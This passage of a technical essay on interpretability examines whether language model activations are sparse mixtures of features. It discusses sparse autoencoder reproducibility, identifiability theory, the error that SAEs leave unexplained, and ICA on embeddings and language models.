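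The artificial mixtures fell in between. Giglemiani and colleagues made one kind by replacing each active component of a real vector with another that was active about equally often, while keeping the coefficients. The distance for these was 24.8. For a second kind, they also imitated the angles between the strongest component and the others, which reduced the distance to 21.7. They conclude that real activations are more than a "bag" of SAE components, since it matters which components appear together.

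However, the ranking depends on how the step size is set. Some targets are further away than others, so Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the experiment with steps that covered the same fraction of the distance to each target. Mixtures of completely random components then matched real activations slightly better than mixtures with imitated angles did. Their discrepancies were 0.19 and 0.22, where 0 means identical distributions, compared with 0.62 for Gaussian points. This version is even stronger evidence for sparse mixtures over Gaussian noise, but weaker evidence for the claim about angles.

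Real activations had wide plateaus around them when used as starting points. The artificial mixtures with imitated angles had plateaus no wider than those around Gaussian points, and the simpler mixtures had even narrower ones. SAE reconstruction error explained little of this difference, so the mixtures lacked some property of real activations.

This result is evidence against a model in which sources switch on independently of one another, a stronger claim than that they add along fixed directions. It may also be evidence against the fitting method, because wrong SAE directions would produce unrealistic mixtures even if real activations were sparse sums. The result comes from one layer of one small model.

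### What SAEs leave unexplained

If activations were exact sparse mixtures, a large enough SAE with well-learned directions should leave almost no error. In practice, the error falls as SAEs grow, but it appears to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They proposed that it has three parts:

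$$x - \hat x = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{errors made by the SAE}.$$

Missing features are sparse sources that the dictionary does not contain. The dense part is anything in the activation that has no sparse description, such as Gaussian noise or a nonlinear feature. The last term covers wrong directions and wrong coefficients.

Engels and colleagues tried to tell the parts apart by predicting the error from the activation with a linear formula. Suppose activations have three perpendicular features and the dictionary contains only two of them. The error is then the third coordinate, which is a linear function of the activation. A linear formula can predict a dense part that occupies its own dimensions just as well. But when the encoder switches a component on by mistake, the error depends on a threshold, so no linear formula can predict it fully.

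Linear formulas predicted 15–72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and 70–95% of the variance of its squared length. Wider SAEs had less predictable error vectors, as expected if they had learned some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active components was fixed. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

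The predictable part is mainly evidence against the fitting method, because it probably includes many features that a larger dictionary would contain. Any dense component of it is evidence against a purely sparse mixture, though that component could still be linear.

Engels and colleagues attribute most of the unpredictable part to the SAE itself. To check this, they used SAE reconstructions, which are exact sparse sums, in place of real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense part and of the SAE's own errors correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method worked poorly on sums of random directions, so it relies on real features resembling SAE directions.

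Other results also suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its components were slightly less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise. Replacing the encoder with a slower search reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is unlikely to fully explain it. The cause could be poorly learned directions, as in the artificial mixtures, or features that are not linear, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

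Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation predicts the activation's own squared length almost perfectly, which they consider reassuring for linear representation. Sparse sums of features can have this property. If two perpendicular features have coefficients of 0 or 2 and 0 or 3, the dot product of any activation with (2, 3) equals its squared length, which is 4 for (2, 0) and 13 for (2, 3). But a Gaussian cloud can have the property too if it lies far enough from the origin. For a single Gaussian variable with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, a linear function predicts 99.5% of the variance of its square. The result would therefore support a sparse mixture only if a Gaussian control with the same mean and covariances did not show it.

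## Would the sources of a sparse mixture be unique, and are they found?

If activations are sparse mixtures, an SAE can find the sources only if the data determine a unique set of directions. Two well-known findings suggest that the data don't determine one.

SAE training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only these starting weights. They paired the components of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its input weights and its directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 components, trained on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,072 components, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Some of the unshared components were easy to interpret, such as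 one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses meaningful features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the components in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The other finding is that larger SAEs often replace a broad component with several narrower ones, which Bricken and others noticed in 2023 and called feature splitting. Chanin and others described a related effect, absorption. For example, a component for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate component for "lion" already covers that word. Leask and others trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and broke many of them into more specific parts. If components keep dividing as SAEs grow, there may be no final set of sources to find.

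### When only one sparse description fits

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of sources could produce both findings. They start from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis,

$$f(x) = Az(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for text $x$, the directions $a_i$ have length 1, and the coefficients $z_i(x)$ are never negative. At most $K$ of them are nonzero for any text. They call these features atoms.

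The theory needs the directions to be different enough that a few of them never nearly cancel. For every list $v$ of coefficients with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. This is the lower restricted isometry property. The number $2K$ appears because subtracting one description with $K$ active atoms from another leaves at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If such a difference can never produce the zero vector, then two different descriptions can never produce the same activation. Random directions usually meet this condition, even when they far outnumber the dimensions, if $K$ is small enough.

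In the room with three speakers, whose directions were (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3), whether the condition holds depends on $K$. If the speakers take turns, $K$ is 1 and the condition holds, because no two directions lie along the same line, so each recording has one explanation. If two can speak at once, $K$ is 2 and the condition fails, because (2, 2) is half the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 3).

The other condition, richness, requires that for every set of $K$ atoms, there are texts that activate those atoms in freely varying amounts. This is demanding, because a thousand atoms with ten active at a time have more than $10^{23}$ combinations. The condition is about possible texts, so no corpus has to contain them all. But some combinations are impossible. For example, no word starts with both "a" and "b", so atoms for those two features would never be active on the same word.

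Peng and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions. A dictionary of the same size that uses $K$ must be identical to $A$, apart from the order of its directions. A smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ active directions for some texts. In the example of the speakers who take turns, $2K$ is enough. Without the direction (2, 2), a dictionary can still rebuild the first voice from (3, 1) and (1, 3), but it needs two active directions instead of one.

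The proof uses the sheets described in the previous section. If $K$ is 2, each pair of atoms spans a plane. If another dictionary can produce the same mixtures using two directions at a time, its planes must cover all the original ones. Two different planes share at most a line, and finitely many lines cannot cover a plane, so each original plane must also be a plane of the other dictionary. The plane of "tree" and "sidewalk" meets the plane of "tree" and "car" only along the direction for "tree", so the other dictionary must contain that direction too.

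Uniqueness does not show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues point out that one could instead take the variety of SAE solutions as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Their answer is that SAEs have fewer directions than there are atoms, and a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ directions recovers every atom for which

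$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor the number of atoms. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the list of recovered atoms gets longer and keeps the earlier entries. Components for rarer atoms can differ from run to run without contradicting the theory.

If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the guarantee covers only about $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ of a dictionary's $m$ atoms, up to a constant factor. For $\alpha = 2$, that is 64 of 4,096 atoms and about 360 of 131,072. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

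They explain the idea with an example. Suppose you see a tree by a sidewalk from your window every day and must describe the view with a limited vocabulary. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but to describe a tree on its own you would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree" instead of "tree". Let "tree" be (1, 0) and "sidewalk" be (0, 1), so that "sidewalktree" is (1, 1) and "nosidewalk" is (0, −1). The lone tree is then (1, 1) + (0, −1). A lone sidewalk needs a third word, "notree", because coefficients can't be negative. The invented vocabulary therefore needs three words to describe what "tree" and "sidewalk" already can.

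The argument is less convincing if the vocabulary is "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree". If each object is either present or absent, one of these words is enough for any scene, while the atoms "tree" and "sidewalk" are both needed for the usual view. Only the assumption that amounts vary freely rules out the three-word vocabulary. A scene with 1 unit of tree and 0.3 of sidewalk is the vector (1, 0.3), which is not a multiple of any of the three words but is a weighted sum of the two atoms. Many properties of text are close to all-or-nothing, such as whether a word starts with "a". If a network represents them with nearly constant coefficients, common combinations may warrant their own directions, and the theorems no longer apply.

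Hierarchies need separate treatment, because a text about dogs is always also about pets. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker version of the recovery theorem for families with one parent and two children. If "pet" has direction (1, 0) and "dog" has direction (0, 1), a text with one unit of each has the vector (1, 1). That vector is also 1.5 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (−0.5, 1), so "dog" could instead have direction (−0.5, 1). A similar substitution works for every text about dogs, and it leaves the same features active on the same texts. The data can therefore determine when "dog" is active, but not its direction. This ambiguity matters for a mixing model, unlike the ambiguity in the order and scale of the sources in ICA.

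The same family illustrates feature splitting. An SAE with only one direction for pets learns a blend of "pet", "dog" and "cat", active on all pet texts. With two directions, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no component responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately, and the general "pet" component returns. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules and suggest that splitting is a problem of medium-sized SAEs. The third direction is useful only if the amounts of "pet" and "dog" vary separately, because the two blends already reconstruct the vectors exactly when each atom is either absent or at full strength.

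### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly so that search software can compare texts by meaning. The two models' vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, respectively. For each model, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 components, on vectors for about 90 million texts. The number of active components increased with SAE size, from 32 to 128.

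The theory predicts that many directions in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 components, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, far more than chance would produce. When they compared the components' coefficients across texts instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

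For the Gemini model, they also trained second SAEs of three sizes from different random weights.

| Components | Matched in a second SAE of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

The last column uses eight larger SAEs in the first row but only two in the last, so its rows are not strictly comparable. At 32,768 components, moving to larger SAEs loses only slightly more directions than changing the random weights does. At 512, most directions recur with new random weights but many disappear in larger SAEs, as we would expect if those directions were molecules. A component can therefore be reproducible without being an atom.

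The middle column also fits the theory's account of random weights, since small dictionaries should contain mostly common atoms. For very small dictionaries, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93% of components matched across runs in SAEs with only 15 components.

Common components were more likely to persist in larger SAEs. For the three largest SAE sizes that could be compared with a larger one, a randomly chosen persistent component was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine of their SAEs shared the most frequently active components and none shared the rarest, but many unshared components were active more often than shared ones. Frequency therefore cannot be the only factor in which components recur.

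The 70% figure supports the theory less than it may seem to, because the theorem guarantees only that some directions persist, and a far lower figure would also have been compatible with it. When Peng and colleagues simulated data from known atoms with the right sparsity, 94–96% of components persisted by the comparison of coefficients, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the real models, only 60–66% did. Possible reasons include the wrong number of active components and structure that is not made of atoms.

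The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. This suggests that similar covariances alone don't explain the SAE matches. But PCA is a weak baseline, because when the data vary almost equally along several directions, a small change in the data can freely rotate the directions PCA finds. One of the five training sets also contained the other four, and only two of the ten pairs had no texts in common.

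The third test looked for parents and children in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the single component that best identified it and tested that component on new examples. At every level of each hierarchy, average accuracy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 components.

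The results for the letter "a" fit the molecular account. With 512 components, a single component responded to 96% of new words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048, the best component for "a" responded to only 24% and 34%, and separate components covered the two-letter groups. With 131,072, the "a" component again responded to most of these words, 95% and 93%.

This is good evidence that broad features do not simply vanish as SAEs grow. It is weaker evidence for atoms, because a larger SAE has more components, and one of them may track a category by chance, as happened with the randomly frozen SAEs in the previous section. The smaller SAEs were also allowed fewer active components than the largest, which had 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing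 too few active components.

### Would data without atoms pass the same tests?

The theorems assume that every vector is an exact sum of atoms, and the recovery theorem also assumes that the SAE's error is close to the lowest possible for its size. Neither assumption is known to hold for real models, and the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct may include dense or nonlinear components. The learned dictionary must also satisfy the isometry property, which ordinary training does not enforce. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that an SAE's coefficients are nearly determined if its dictionary approximately satisfies such a condition, and the paper's modified SAEs were more stable than standard TopK SAEs.

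The choice of models also matters, because a language model uses its vectors for further computation rather than for comparing texts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

Persistence could also have the simpler explanation that texts cluster by topic. Suppose each text belonged to exactly one of many topics, and all texts on a topic had nearly the same vector. A small SAE would do best by pointing its components at the largest topics, and larger SAEs would keep those and add smaller ones. Different collections of texts would share the topics that are common in both. The data would pass the first two tests even though no sources were added together. Nested topics could pass the third, because one can always write the centre of a narrow group as the centre of the broader group plus an offset.

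Some components in the largest Gemini SAE look like clusters of near-identical texts. One responds to the standard sentence on food labels about percent daily values and a 2,000-calorie diet. Any SAE is likely to learn a component for such a sentence if it occurs often enough, so the component's persistence is little evidence about whether activations are mixtures.

Peng and colleagues compare their SAEs with K-means, a standard clustering method. As the number of clusters grows, all the clusters become smaller, whereas larger SAEs keep about as many broad components as small ones. This is partly due to how the methods work, because K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, while an SAE can use up to 128 components for it. They do not report how many cluster centres persist across sizes, or train SAEs on artificial clustered data or on an untrained network's vectors. Nobody else appears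 to have trained SAEs on either since the paper came out in October 2026.

The closest existing check compares SAEs with different random starting weights rather than different sizes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 components on a middle layer of GPT-2. They call a component stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. In the main setup, 52% of components were stable and 10% were unstable. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and most components were unstable, although many still received high interpretability scores.

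An untrained network would probably also fail the test across sizes, since a direction that does not recur at one size is unlikely to recur at all larger ones. Stability is therefore a more demanding measure than interpretability scores. This failure would not rule out the clustering explanation, because distinct clusters may form only during training.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions of the unstable components were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and that these dimensions were largely the same from run to run. In artificial data with 32 dimensions, the researchers gave 80 features general directions and put another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a component for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. The 20 violate the isometry property because any three directions in a plane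 are linearly dependent, so many different combinations of them produce the same vector. The SAEs could therefore find the plane but not the directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this need not explain every unstable component in a real model. Curved features, discussed in a later section, may be another cause.

Stability can also be an artefact of the training setup. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design to its runs starting from the same weights. Shared starting weights do not seem to explain the results of Peng and colleagues, because persistence hardly changed when they trained the smaller SAEs from new random weights.

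### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong parts

Other theorems show how an SAE can fail even when the data are exactly a sparse mixture. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies simple SAEs without offsets, for features whose overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The true directions are an optimal solution, but the coefficients can still be wrong. In one example, three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, which leaves the vector (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's coefficients are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the vector perfectly, but the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third seems to be absent. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers both the directions and the coefficients if features are so rare that two are almost never active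 at once.

This does not contradict the atomic theory, because the isometry property rules out opposite directions. However, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored rare features in pairs of opposite directions and could still recover them, so the property is stricter than recovery requires. The theory would not cover a language model that stored its features this way.

The problem is more serious when an SAE has more components than there are features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that the equations for perfect reconstruction then have many solutions, some of which contain none of the true directions. For example, suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one feature is active at a time, and an SAE has instead learned (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For the input (1, 0), the first two components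 are active at 0.71 each, and their sum is (1, 0). For (0, 1), the first and third are active at 0.71 each, and their sum is (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero, but every learned direction is 45 degrees away from the nearest true one.

This false solution uses two active components where the true one uses a single feature. An SAE that allowed only one couldn't use it, so the result is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, which compares dictionaries by size and by the number of active directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly proves that, under suitable conditions, the data determine a minimal set of features even if their number is unknown. But nobody knows the right number of active components for a real model either. Allowing too few produces molecules, and allowing too many makes false solutions like this one possible.

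Training can also stop at a poor solution. In an example from the *Unified Theory* paper, an SAE has two components to represent two features with perpendicular directions. One component responds to both features, with a direction halfway between them, and the other never activates. Adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't improve this solution, so training can get stuck there. The paper proves that such solutions are widespread and that hierarchies create ones that look like absorption. For example, one component may respond only to border collies while another responds to every other breed of dog.

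The type of SAE affects how often these failures occur. The same paper includes a test with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, about ten of them active at once. TopK SAEs with 16,000 components recovered 85% of the directions almost exactly, while ReLU SAEs recovered none. The ReLU SAEs' best match for a true direction had an average similarity of 0.2, barely more than the roughly 0.15 expected from the best of 16,000 random directions. Yet ReLU SAEs are more reproducible on real activations. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% of ReLU SAE components were unstable, compared with 10% for TopK SAEs with about as many active components. The two studies used different data, but a training method may consistently find the wrong directions.

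## Are the components statistically independent?

ICA doesn't require choosing a dictionary size or a number of active components, so it avoids two of the choices that can lead an SAE to the wrong directions. But its guarantee of a unique answer requires the sources to be statistically independent. This is doubtful for a language model, because the topic, vocabulary and grammar of a text all depend on one another.

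### Two loudspeakers with one volume control

Whitening makes signals uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose two loudspeakers share a volume control $v$, which is at 1 half of the time and at 3 the other half. At each instant they emit

$$s_1 = va, \qquad s_2 = vb,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are separate coin flips worth 1 or −1. The signals have zero correlation, because a positive value of one comes with a positive value of the other as often as with a negative one. But their squares rise and fall together. Whenever the first signal is 3, the second must be 3 or −3.

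Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measure such dependence by scaling each signal to mean 0 and variance 1 and averaging the product of two signals' squares, $E(S_i^2S_j^2)$, which is 1 for independent signals. Before scaling, the loudspeaker signals each have variance 5 and the product of their squares averages (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the measure is 41/25 = 1.64.

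ICA still recovers the two signals on every new sample, although they are clearly dependent. It does so because kurtosis is farther from zero for either signal alone than for any blend of the two. The kurtosis of a blend at angle $\theta$ is $1.64(1 + 4\cos^2\theta\sin^2\theta) - 3$, which is −1.36 for either signal alone and 0.28 for an equal blend.

The aim of ICA is to minimise the mutual information between the components,

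$$I = \sum_i H(S_i) - H(S_1,\dots,S_d),$$

which is zero only if they are independent. Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. After whitening, ICA can only rotate the data, and a rotation doesn't change the last term. ICA therefore looks for the rotation with the lowest sum of separate entropies. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, so this amounts to making the components as non-Gaussian as possible. Some rotation always has the lowest sum, even if $I$ is still far above zero there. A successful fit is therefore no test of independence.

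### The dispute over brain scans

If ICA can succeed with dependent sources, something other than independence may explain its successes. Brain researchers argued about this in the case of functional MRI, which records a series of images of brain activity. They use ICA to split the images into maps of regions that are active together. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most popular ICA algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work well on these images because the components are sparse.

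Their evidence included artificial maps, each with a box of active points on an inactive background. With small boxes, both algorithms separated the maps well, even when the overlap between boxes made the maps somewhat dependent. With medium and large boxes, both failed, and the positions of the boxes made little difference.

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with strictly independent sources that had the same distributions. They also tried ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that isn't designed for one particular shape of distribution. The table gives the separation error, where 0 is perfect and below 0.1 is good.

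| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the sources | FastICA | Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The standard algorithms failed where the distributions had two peaks and a kurtosis close to a Gaussian's, which violates the algorithms' assumptions. ICA-EBM succeeded in every case, so ICA itself does not require sparse sources. Calhoun and colleagues also stress that the standard algorithms did best with the very large boxes, where the sources were least sparse by the original definition.

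This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the original definition of sparsity counts active points, whereas ICA subtracts the mean first. If a box fills nearly the whole map, the source is close to its usual value at most points and far from it only in the small background. It is sparse in that sense, which is why its kurtosis is so high.

Both sides accept that ICA can separate some sources that are not strictly independent, and Calhoun and colleagues say this was already well known. FastICA, which researchers have applied to language models, works best on components that are usually near zero and occasionally large. Any useful components it finds in those models may therefore be sparse but still depend on one another.

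### ICA on language models

*ICA Lens* applies FastICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activation vectors from each layer. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the directions, and by the usual standard it has converged only when every direction has stopped moving. Only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers met this standard.

Dividing each vector by its length before centring and whitening reduced the influence of a few very long vectors and raised the number of converged layers to 8. Accepting a fit when 95% of the directions had settled raised it to 10. For layers that still fail, the method halves the number of components and tries again. The benefit of dividing by length depended on the amount of data. With 100,000 vectors, 7 layers met the strict standard with or without it. Convergence only shows that the directions have stopped moving, which also happens with the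 two loudspeakers.

The paper then compares the kurtosis of three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian, directions from public SAEs were less so, and ICA directions were the least Gaussian. ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions, so its result shows that the algorithm worked. The SAE result is less circular because SAEs aren't trained to maximise kurtosis, but they are trained to be sparse, and sparse coefficients tend to have high kurtosis.

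Some of the high kurtosis could be due to chance. In a million vectors of pure Gaussian noise, a direction pointing straight at one vector has an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 5 in Gemma's 2,304. One GPT-2 component, which responds to the word "after", reaches 298, so chance cannot explain it. But several of the 50 hand-labelled Gemma components are below 5, so their kurtosis alone is weak evidence of structure.

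Many components are easy to interpret. Annotators found labels for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. The labels range from single words and letters to video-game discourse and references back to one of two alternatives. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

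The ICA components also did well on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. One test trains a classifier on a few components to recognise, for example, news about world affairs. On this test, ICA was competitive with public SAEs, which have many more components, and consistently better than PCA. Another test removes the components most associated with a category and checks whether the activations lose information about that category but not others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed few components, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it when the test removed many.

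These results show that non-Gaussian directions are useful, but none of them measures whether the components are independent. The examples suggest that they are not. When GPT-2 reads "Maya stopped at the bank", the strongest components at "bank" in one middle layer include one for finance and one for currencies. Texts about finance mention currencies more often than other texts do, so these two components are probably not independent.

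### What dividing by length does to the model

*ICA Lens* divides each activation by its length before analysing it, so its results describe which way activations point, not how long they are. Like the normalisation inside a transformer, this division keeps the directions fixed but rescales all of an activation's coefficients by the same factor.

Dividing each vector by its length can remove dependence. The loudspeakers' vector $(va, vb)$ has length $v\sqrt2$, so dividing by it leaves only the two coin flips, each scaled to 0.71, and these are independent. The division can also remove misleading kurtosis. If $a$ and $b$ are Gaussian instead of coin flips, the changing volume gives every direction an excess kurtosis of 1.92, so all directions look non-Gaussian even though none differs from the others. Activation vectors also vary in length, so some of the kurtosis in raw activations may have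 the same cause.

The division can create dependence too. Suppose two signals are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. After the division, every point lies on a circle of radius 1, so if the first value is 0.8, the second must be 0.6 or −0.6.

In any number of dimensions, vectors of length 1 can be an exact linear mixture of strictly independent sources only if each source has at most two possible values. If sources are independent, any one of them can take each of its values while the others stay fixed. Changing only that source moves the activation vector along a straight line, and a straight line crosses a sphere at most twice. A source that can be absent, weak or strong has three values and so violates this condition, however well the mixing model describes the raw activations.

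In a space with many dimensions, dividing by length can create very little dependence. For points spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions, $E(S_i^2S_j^2)$ is 768/770, or 0.997. The division therefore rules out exact independence but not near-independence, which researchers have to measure.

### The dependence that remains

The available measurements come from word embeddings rather than language models. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found that ICA describes many words with a few interpretable components each. For example, "ferrari" scores high on a component for cars and on another for Italian things.

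They also ran ICA separately on embeddings for different languages and found largely the same components. After matching the English components with those of five other languages, they could pick the correct translation of a word 19% of the time, compared with less than 1% for PCA. A supervised method that learned from translation pairs reached 85%. Because the embeddings were trained separately for each language, the overlap suggests that the components reflect something the languages share, but it does not show that the components are independent.

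Oyama and colleagues measured the dependence directly, using 300 ICA components of embeddings for 253,854 words. Some pairs behaved as if they were independent. The component for dishes and the one for statesmen and astronomers had a value of 0.99. Other pairs were far from 1:

- dishes and beer, 1.93
- blood and mental disorders, 2.12
- DNA and acids, 2.32

These values are easiest to interpret if we treat each component as either on or off for each word. The measure is then roughly the number of words that have both components, divided by the number expected by chance. If each component were on for 1% of words, independence would predict that 1 word in 10,000 has both, and a value of 2.32 would mean that about 2.3 in 10,000 do. Words with both the DNA and acids components include "ribose" and "biosynthesis". The six words that contribute most to the average supply only about 0.07 of the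 2.32, so a few outliers do not explain the result.

The dependence is still modest compared with what is possible. For two identical components, the measure would equal their excess kurtosis plus 3, or 33 if their excess kurtosis were 30. The examples also come from the most dependent of 44,850 pairs, so they show that the components are not all independent of each other, but not how dependent a typical pair is.

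The dependence that ICA cannot remove at least partly reflects ordinary relationships between topics. Oyama and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether a component was more closely related to its most dependent partner or to a weakly dependent one. It chose the most dependent partner 69% of the time and the weakly dependent one 27%. With the fifth most dependent partner in place of the first, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. *ICA Lens* reports no such values for language models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

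Even a low value would not show that the underlying features are independent, because whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated. Suppose a model has separate features for "is in French" and "contains accented letters", with a correlation of 0.5. In the whitened data, the directions that read these two features are 60 degrees apart. ICA can only return perpendicular directions, so its errors on the two features must add up to at least 30 degrees. The components may then be nearly independent because of these errors, even though the features are correlated.

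### How correlated features change the directions

Correlations may also affect which directions a network learns. In the toy networks with independent features, overlap between directions caused false readings, so training spread the directions apart. But if two features often occur together, a reading of one caused by the other is often correct.

Suppose again that two features share one dimension and each is 1 with probability $p$, but both are 1 with probability $q$ instead of $p^2$. The code that gives them opposite directions then has an average squared error of $2q$.

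The network could instead give both features the same direction and read each as half of the sum. This is correct when both or neither are active. When only one is active, both readings are ½, which makes the squared error ½. Exactly one feature is active with probability $2(p-q)$, so the average error is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2(p-q) = p-q.$$

The shared direction is better if $q > p/3$, that is, if when one feature occurs, the other also occurs more than a third of the time. If the features never occur together, opposite directions cause no error.

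When Elhage and colleagues added correlations between features to their toy networks, features that tended to occur together received perpendicular directions if there was room and similar directions if there wasn't. Features that excluded each other tended to receive opposite directions. So the angle between two directions can reflect how often the features occur together in the training data. The superposition hypothesis alone does not predict this, because it is only the claim that the directions overlap.

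Source separation is harder when features occur together, because their coefficients are hard to tell apart and a network with too few dimensions may also give them similar directions. If two features share a single direction, the activation contains only the sum of their coefficients, and no decomposition method can recover the two features from it.

### Independence from one token to the next

So far, independence has concerned different components at the same token. An SAE also treats different tokens separately, because its training loss is a sum with one term per token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this sum as a statement about probabilities. Minimising the loss is equivalent to looking for the most probable coefficients, given the activations and a prior, which describes what coefficients one expects in advance. Adding penalties corresponds to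 multiplying probabilities, so the prior for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the list of coefficients at token $t$. In this prior, the coefficients at one token give no information about those at the next, and the expected number of active components is the same throughout the text.

In real activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, Lubana and colleagues could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector by combining the vectors of 500 earlier tokens. Five hundred random directions would capture only about 12% in Llama and 22% in Gemma. The vectors also occupied more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that more features are active there. The number of dimensions grew almost not at all in artificial data with the same statistics at every position.

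A TopK SAE is poorly suited to this because its number of active components is fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove that if activations vary smoothly in more dimensions than the SAE has active components, an accurate SAE must sometimes use different components for neighbouring points.

An SAE can give related tokens related coefficients despite its independence prior. If two neighbouring tokens have the same activation vector, the SAE gives them the same coefficients whatever the prior, but the loss doesn't favour related coefficients for related tokens. Correlation between tokens is also compatible with the linear mixing model, which doesn't specify how coefficients change over a text. Such correlations can help to identify sources, as they do in methods that separate signals by their patterns over time.

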